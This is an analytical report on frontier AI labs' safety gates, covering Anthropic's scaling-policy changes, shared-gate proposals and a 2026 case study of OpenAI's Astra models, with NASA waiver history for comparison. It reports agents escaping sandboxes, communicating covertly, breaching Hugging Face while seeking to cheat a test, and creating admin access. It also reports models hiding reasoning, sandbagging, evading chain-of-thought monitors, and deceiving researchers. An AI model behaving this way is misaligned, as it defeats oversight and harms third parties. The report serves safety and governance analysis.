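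The commitment was never unconditional. Williams and Freund point out that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, made this exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers believed the promise to pause was binding.

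Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It worries that if it pauses, less careful companies will set the pace, but it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it removed the gate before competitors had forced it to choose between pausing and continuing.

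Anthropic gave three further reasons when it announced the change. First, its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political mood had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

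These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Ambiguous tests make it hard to convince other companies and governments, but they don't prevent a developer from holding. Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. If a safeguard is impossible and the danger is real, the developer has a reason to hold. The impossibility is a reason to go ahead only if stopping alone would do more harm than good, so that argument depends on the third premise.

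Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any gate where the developer judges its own model has this flaw. Anthropic could have corrected it by using an outside evaluator, without removing the gate.

Anthropic replaced the promise with several measures. It now publishes the Risk Reports described earlier and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals such as keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. The company grades its own progress on these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. It also added the competitor clauses described below and kept all its existing protections.

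Anthropic weakened or removed some future gates. It had committed to protecting its model weights against theft by states, but now recommends this for the industry instead. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

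Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three choices for a company that couldn't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind, or it could use the exception and be tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. It could also drop the promise, explain why and publish more information. They preferred this third choice because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

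They also listed serious objections. The change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and publishing a report of high risk won't cause the same alarm as a pause. Other companies may weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. The new system relies mostly on Anthropic's judgment of itself. And if the problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more on this last point, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that the law require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators.

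Honesty is a good defence of the new wording, but it doesn't settle whether the new rule is better. The two rules differ most when Anthropic knows little about its competitors, because missing evidence used to favour holding and now favours going ahead. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to meet the higher standard unless a competitor was passing the threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under the new one, it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful or clear evidence that they are behind.

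Williams and Freund also leave out a fourth choice. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional gate for dangers that arise inside the company, where competitors' behaviour is mostly irrelevant, and made only its misuse rules depend on what others release.

Version 3.1 followed on 2 April and added that the competitor clauses don't prevent Anthropic from taking other precautions, and that the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in cases those clauses don't cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this sentence, and its change log describes the April edits as mostly clarification. The sentence helps employees who want to argue for a pause, because it shows that the policy doesn't rule one out. But it isn't a gate, because it sets no criterion for pausing, and Anthropic could consider a pause, reject it and still comply.

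Amodei went a little further in November, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Such a unilateral stop is hard to reconcile with the claim that stopping alone may make the world less safe. He did not describe the evidence that would convince the company of this impossibility.

### The competitor clauses now in force

Two of Anthropic's three clauses apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a long delay could end the duty by giving competitors time to catch up.

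If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that all competitors at or near that level can make such an argument, it must delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. This clause doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless or secretive. The third clause covers any model. When a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay.

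Anthropic also has a reporting rule for marginal risk. If it judges that the industry's systems pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

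| Clause | What follows | Evidence needed about competitors | Can the company get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It delays until risk is contained or the lead is gone | No competitor will soon have a comparable model | Rarely, because unreleased models and training plans are secret |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It delays until it matches them | Every relevant competitor can make a strong safety argument | Only if all of them publish their arguments or admit outside evaluators |
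| A competitor has a better safeguard | It tries to match it, without necessarily delaying | How well the safeguard works and what it costs | Often, if the competitor publishes its methods |
| Anthropic relies on marginal risk | The board and the Trust must approve if the argument is important | How competitors' models and safeguards compare | Largely for public models, poorly for internal ones |
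| A competitor releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own | What the system can do and how easily people can misuse it | Mostly, because testers can use a released system |

OpenAI's clause is the better design for a safety gate because safeguards stay in place when evidence is missing, and the evidence it requires is the easiest to collect. Its main weakness is that it relies on a judgment that overall risk won't rise. A second unsafe system may add risk, for example if the safer company has customers who would never have tried its competitor. The clause also lets developers lower their safeguards toward those of the least careful one, although each must remain somewhat safer than that developer.

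A company writing its own clause could improve on both by allowing the comparison only for misuse of released models, having outside testers measure the competitor's safeguards, and treating the result as a waiver that expires when the competitor fixes the problem. It should leave the clause out for dangers inside the company.

### Proposals for shared gates

If developers agreed on the same gates, none would have to guess what the others were doing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that, for a pause to hold, Anthropic thought the leading labs would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. OpenAI has since paused its most capable models for part of September after an incident. His forecast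 was therefore too strong for one company, but a short pause by that company falls far short of an industry agreement.

*An Alien Mind*, which Pachocki published on 6 September, argues that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety bars. Developers would build up safety cases for more capable models, and auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce the bars. The essay doesn't set the level of any bar, choose among the enforcers or explain what should trigger a slowdown in the meantime, so a company could agree with all of it without changing what it does.

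Pachocki's next proposal, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), was much more specific. He argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pre-training. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. According to 苏 (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for GPT-6. At about 0.76, models began to solve a series of challenging mathematical problems. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a loss of 0.99 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1.

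Developers would agree not to cross a certain loss until their safety monitoring met a required standard. Pachocki expects that new abilities nobody can yet foresee may appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which is a good reason to put a gate before that range. A developer can measure the loss before the model starts reinforcement learning with tools.

Perplexity misses a lot of progress, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Most of the improvement between the two came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason, so a perplexity gate would have stayed open throughout.

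The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported a similar objection from Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, who warned on 4 December that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan's objection is strong because the model that broke into Hugging Face was still in development.

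Kaplan also pointed out that each company measures its loss on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable. An outside evaluator could partly fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text and scoring them per character, since companies divide text into fragments differently. The Rupture Brief found no provision for outside checks in Pachocki's essay, or in one that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November. Perplexity would work best alongside a capability evaluation, with either one able to force a review.

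Amodei's proposal begins with the checking. In September he set out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

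Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This step is the most useful part of the plan for conditional gates, because evaluators inside several companies could provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's own clauses require. The second step is harder. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is a likely obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

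In November he outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without limit), and pacing of frontier development. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. On 30 November, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations to perplexity but had not named a specific measure.

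| Proposal | Trigger | Proof required | Enforcer | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, *An Alien Mind* | Scaling beyond what safety evidence supports | Safety cases covering alignment and monitoring | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies | The level of the bar and who sets it |
| Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence* | Loss reaching an agreed limit | Monitoring that meets an agreed standard | No outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief | How to compare companies and cover later training |
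| Amodei, both essays | Progress faster than agreed limits | Confirmation by outside evaluators that models are aligned and safeguarded | Embedded evaluators, backed by legislation | Which measure of progress to use, and what companies may legally agree |

Competitors in other countries are the hardest obstacle to any shared gate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than the US lead over China, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland accepts that a competitor's behaviour can justify going ahead,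 but he would stop first to find out whether the competitor follows. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires a stop only after there is evidence about competitors.

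## A worked case: OpenAI's Astra models in 2026

OpenAI enforced several gates in the second half of 2026 without waiting for its competitors to do the same. On 7 August it tightened its controls on its Astra model and paused part of the work on it, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It released Astra on 3 September and held back the next version on 28 September. OpenAI explained most of these decisions in public, so outsiders can compare what the company knew with what it did.

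### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it had no plans to release. It intended the agents in many of these runs to work alone and offline. Some of them found that they could use a shared internal service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. In July, agents taking a very difficult hacking test did this on a much larger scale. They broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test, and also broke into part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to one of the research models. Astra wasn't involved. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a model from the same family as Astra used access that earlier agents had left behind to create an administrator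 login inside OpenAI.

OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the message board but decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' traffic knocked the shared service offline. Security staff rebuilt it and removed exposed credentials, and the evaluations restarted. The leaders handling the repair didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Restarting the evaluations was a decision to begin a new stage, and OpenAI made it without considering evidence that some of its staff had held for more than a month.

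OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and look for signs of unauthorised actions. They covered many of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The evaluations also lacked many of the protections OpenAI applies to its public products, because the company wanted to see what the models could do.

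OpenAI later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An alert alone also isn't enough, as the one on 27 June showed.

### The August pause and the first finding about Astra

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some training for Astra. By 6 August the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", an OpenAI speaker said in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems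 before Hugging Face* (2026). The slowdown therefore began before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra's abilities. Chief executive Sam Altman said that no single event had led to the slowdown and pointed to several research findings showing varying degrees of misalignment, according to 杨宸's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

That night, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model counts as Critical if it has the ability described earlier to find and exploit unknown flaws, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

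OpenAI wrote this threshold long before it had a model to judge, as a gate requires. It also treated doubt as a reason to act, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. But it hadn't specified the safeguards that a Critical model would need, and it had promised in its framework to halt development of such a model until it did. When OpenAI announced the finding, it also announced a list of stricter controls, and it paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet them.

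This was a reasonable way to handle a potentially dangerous model, because work inside a secure environment could produce evidence at lower risk. It was also milder than the halt in the framework. OpenAI was writing the requirements while it had expensive research on hold, which is when the temptation to set them at a convenient level is greatest.

### The conditions for resuming and their price

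OpenAI now requires a stronger sandbox for any workload that runs code written by a model. It has also cut risky workloads off from the internet, removed shared services that agents might exploit, and reduced standing access rights. Astra and all cybersecurity work get the strictest version of these controls. On 18 August a significant number of workloads had not yet moved to the new environments, and safety and alignment research went first.

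The compulsory monitoring described earlier includes evaluations, which closes the gap that the July agents used. It has covered all of Astra's tool use since 7 August. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat safeguards.

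OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something. If the alert is critical, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is false or pause the work, so an agent could have about an hour after detection before the work is paused. That would have been fast enough in July, when the intrusion took days, but it might not be for a model that can do damage in minutes.

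The 30-minute rule directly addresses the mistake of 27 June. That alert was genuine, so nobody could have shown it was false, and the rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as critical. But the rule depends on people following it, and in the September incident described earlier, work continued for two and a half hours.

OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% applies to inference, the computing a model uses to produce its reasoning and actions, not to all training spending. If a run used $50 million of monitored inference, monitoring would add about $10 million. OpenAI warned that the figure varies substantially between workloads. It didn't publish the cost of the delays, which may well have exceeded the cost of monitoring.

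Outsiders couldn't check whether these conditions were strict enough. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigate the incident on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, but they could indicate where a redaction mattered. They investigated what the agents had done but not OpenAI's planned fixes, so they gave no independent view on whether it was safe to resume. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw OpenAI's own review, as OpenAI (2026) announced in July.

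### The largest run restarts

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after holding it back longer than the others. It had said it was waiting because it wanted to do smaller runs and evaluations first, to test its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It repeated this on 26 August, two days before the restart.

When OpenAI announced the restart on 1 September, it justified the decision by saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. That is a different kind of evidence from the kind it lacked when it stopped the run, and OpenAI didn't connect the restart to any result from the smaller runs. The same announcement contains good alignment results for Astra, but the large run was for future versions of Astra, so those results are at best indirect evidence about it. OpenAI may have had the evidence it wanted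 and left it out of a short public summary.

It is also unclear how much of the run OpenAI had completed before the hold. In August the company called the run "planned", but in September it wrote of having "restarted" a run that was "previously paused". If the run was already under way, the hold was a somewhat harder decision than it first appeared, because OpenAI had already spent money on the run.

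In the September incident, three weeks after the restart, an agent in training got past the network controls. The agent may have come from a different run, but OpenAI had tested its research environments in August by attacking them, and those tests evidently missed at least one way out. It is easier to show that certain controls are in place than to show that skilled attackers can't get past them, but only showing the second would have answered the question at this gate.

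### From Critical to release in two days

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unknown flaws during the test. In a separate expert-led assessment, it discovered unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

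In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The Critical label never stopped anything by itself, because OpenAI applied it only when the company believed it had already met the requirements. Most of the useful work happened in the preceding weeks, while OpenAI was acting on the suspicion that the label applied.

OpenAI separated the risk that people would misuse Astra from the risk that Astra would take harmful actions nobody had asked for. Its main published figure on misuse was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters and account checks would have to stop the roughly one request in 12 that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI didn't state what refusal rate it had required, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement was enough.

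OpenAI tested for unwanted actions with scenarios based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and checked whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure. Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is good evidence that OpenAI had fixed the known failure, but weaker evidence about other situations, because OpenAI had designed both the training and the test with that failure in mind. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, described earlier, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, a figure that is hard to interpret but well above zero.

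OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Some organisations got it that day, and paying ChatGPT users and customers of its cloud services got it over the next several days, according to OpenAI's release notice. Only a small group of alpha testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with members of the Daybreak programme to follow. OpenAI accepted that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including by people defending their own systems.

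OpenAI was sensible to restrict the most dangerous ability to people whose access it could withdraw. But the alpha only limited one kind of use, and general release did not depend on its success. Even if it had, two days would have been too short to learn much from the alpha.

OpenAI's criterion for release was the phrase "sufficiently minimized", which it had written into its framework beforehand. It published considerable evidence that it had met this criterion. That evidence would have been more persuasive if OpenAI had also said publicly, in August, which results would have made it delay the release.

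### Whether OpenAI could monitor Astra

OpenAI intended monitoring to catch harmful actions that its alignment training failed to prevent. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes get sabotage past them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

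Earlier that week, the technology publication The Information had reported that part of Astra used an unusual design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains how it works. An ordinary reasoning model writes out each step and reads it back before taking the next. A "looped" model can pass its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times without writing any text. This saves a lot of computing, but those steps don't appear in the text that a monitor checks.

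Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had worked out what happened at Hugging Face largely by reading the models' reasoning. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, argued that other companies might take the method further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked chief scientist Jakub Pachocki to lead work on a common standard.

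Some of the evidence doesn't depend on Astra's design. Semafor reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers who investigated the July incident, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". According to the technology site The Stack, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI was "deeply worried" by the trend and wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring currently had no good substitute.

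Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design, and said that strengthening it was a core goal of OpenAI's research. OpenAI also said it hadn't intentionally made Astra write out less of its reasoning, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

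Whether OpenAI intended the change matters for judging its motives, but not for judging the model's safety. The company's better argument for release was that Astra had evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to, and that it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. The monitors check the model's actions as well as what it writes, so they can still detect misbehaviour when the model hides its reasoning.

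This argument is partly circular. OpenAI relied on good alignment results to make up for weaker monitoring, but it needs monitoring mainly in case the alignment results are wrong. A model that was misaligned and good at hiding it would pass the alignment tests, produce few flags in the simulation and evade the monitors. These safeguards overlap like the two tests in the earlier invented example, so passing all of them lowers the risk by less than it seems to.

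OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability carefully and published the unwelcome finding that it had declined, but the release gate had no announced minimum, so the decline had no set consequence. OpenAI could have required the monitors to catch a stated share of planted sabotage that the model was trying to hide, and held the release if they caught less. The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI should have held Astra back, because Astra apparently behaved better than Sol, the model customers would otherwise have kept using.

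Outside checks would also help. A week after the release, Redwood Research (2026) proposed that companies regularly report, with outside verification, how far their models' designs allow hidden reasoning. Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to assess and report monitorability, and the EU's code of practice turns such reports into a filing to the AI Office, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) noted. The filing informs the regulator, but it doesn't set a level of monitorability below which a company must not proceed.

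### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had expected to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it announced that it was holding the model back after its researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In August the company had identified persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of the causes of the Hugging Face incident, so it appears to have applied that lesson.

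Reports differ on what OpenAI decided. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called it a delay, which would be a hold. Gangwar (2026), relying on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, which would be a stop, at least for that version. Gangwar added that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

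This is the case's best evidence that one of OpenAI's gates can change an outcome. The model was nearly ready and customers would have paid for it, so the pressure to release it from sunk costs and competition should have been at its highest. The decision was still less severe than abandoning a whole generation of models, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI could use most of what it had learned from GPT-6.1 in the next version. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when appearing cautious may have been useful, though that timing doesn't invalidate the test results.

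OpenAI evidently had a "bar," but this is a weak point because the company didn't publish the level or how far the model fell short. Outsiders also can't tell whether it was the same bar that GPT-6 Astra had cleared 25 days earlier.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, which would fit a decision to rework the model. To confirm this, an auditor would need to know whether OpenAI repeated the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed and kept the same pass mark. The auditor should also ask for tests that the developers hadn't used during the rework, because GPT-6.2 might have learned to pass the old ones without improving elsewhere.

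| Decision | Was the criterion written beforehand? | What opened or shut the gate? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting evaluations in July | None made public | Repairs to a shared service | Partly, and only after the incident |
| Tightening controls on Astra, 7 August | The threshold was; the safeguards weren't | Tests that couldn't rule out Critical ability | Not at the time, though OpenAI promised outside tests |
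| Ending the two-week pause | None made public | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No; the outside inquiry excluded the fixes |
| Restarting the largest run, 28 August | OpenAI wrote the requirements during the hold | The new requirements were in place | No |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Yes, in vague terms | Tests of misuse, alignment and monitoring | Partly, from published results |
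| Holding GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Apparently, but OpenAI didn't publish it | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | No |

The table has no column for who decided because the entries would be nearly identical. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership decides after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. OpenAI didn't disclose in its August and early September announcements what the group recommended or who gave the final approval. After the July incident, the company promised clearer internal rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Publishing the approver's name and any dissent with each restart would take very little effort.

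### Anthropic's delay and the concerns of staff

Anthropic has described a delay at an earlier stage. In November, a spokesperson said the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Anthropic's policy has no fixed gate at this stage, so the delay seems to have been voluntary.

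However, there is much less public evidence about Anthropic's delay than about Astra. As reported, the spokesperson didn't identify the model, the length of the delay or the security improvement that ended it. The spokesperson was also responding to an article about staff who feared that their companies were being reckless. The remark supports the claim that Anthropic sometimes slows down for safety, but it doesn't show whether the company set a condition in advance and waited until it was met.

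Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Both companies have had trouble containing or controlling such models in tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Some staff think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

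These sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The article also contains no test results that would let a reader judge how dangerous the models are. Still, the description of hidden reasoning agrees with what OpenAI measured in Astra and with the concern Korbak expressed under his own name. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

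Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but OpenAI never meant to release the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company that responds to a failed release gate by using the model more heavily internally needs an internal deployment gate that is at least as strict about the model's own behaviour as the release gate.

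## Waived and overlapping gates in engineering and medicine

A project that fails a gate criterion sometimes has a good reason to go ahead anyway. It is difficult to allow this without making the criterion worthless. NASA has detailed rules for waivers, and it also lost a crew in 1986 after repeatedly waiving a launch restriction. Weapons programmes and vaccine developers have faced the related problem of whether to begin the next stage before the evidence from the current one is complete.

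### How a waiver is meant to work

Under NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), staff must comply with every requirement unless someone with the authority to do so formally grants relief. NASA calls such requests an expected and accepted part of setting requirements. This is sensible, because people who are afraid to ask for a waiver may break the rule quietly instead. The request has to include:

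- the requirement, and how the project wants to depart from it
- why the project can't comply, or why complying would be undesirable
- how the departure changes the risk to the public, the workforce, the crew and the mission
- when the project will comply, if it ever will
- what the project will do instead to manage the risk
- what the project's safety officials think of the technical case
- formal agreement from the people who would bear any risk to human safety, or from their representatives

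An AI developer would struggle with the last item. It can ask its employees and testers to accept a risk, but it can't ask everyone a cyberattack might harm.

Under NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), an older and more detailed standard, a waiver needs two separate decisions. A safety official decides whether the request is within NASA's policy, and then a manager senior to the person asking decides whether to accept the added risk. NASA's head of safety personally decides on waivers of the requirements for spacecraft that carry people, and on any waiver granted at a lower level if somebody files a dissent against it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by comparison, can only make recommendations.

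An archived NASA presentation, *Technical Authority Process*, states the principle behind this arrangement, that nobody can grade their own work. *Waiver FAQs* adds that one named individual has to be responsible, because without one nobody is really responsible.

The 2010 standard is fairly strict about time limits for waivers. Projects use its form to state how long they need the waiver, for example until launch or until a particular month, and plans for managing the risk must include dates or milestones. Officials at a worksite can approve an urgent waiver, but only for the immediate operation and a specific period, and the usual officials must review it afterwards.

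The 2021 rules are looser because they let a project answer the question about future compliance by stating that it will never comply. A permanent waiver effectively changes the criterion, so an AI developer should require the same approval and publicity for it as for any other change to its safety framework.

### Challenger and the waived launch constraint

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, made by Morton Thiokol. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed.

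By the end of 1982, NASA had accepted that the second ring might not seal once the booster was under pressure, so the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a single failure. A senior official waived the rule on 28 March 1983, shortly before the next flight. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, two managers indicated that NASA had approved the waiver so that the shuttle could fly, but the official who signed it denied this. Long afterwards, some documents at Thiokol and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, still described the joint as having a backup.

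In February 1984, a shuttle returned with damage to O-rings in both boosters. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Because of this 0.005-inch margin, Marshall recorded that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches". NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints that April and received the final answer 16 months later, after nine more shuttle flights.

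One of those flights came back with erosion on a second ring, which meant the first had failed. In July 1985 NASA responded with a launch constraint, a formal restriction that someone had to resolve or waive before each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed the constraint and waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission found that the senior managers responsible for the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the commission found no mention of the problem in the paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews.

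On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at liftoff would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had some of the worst damage. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

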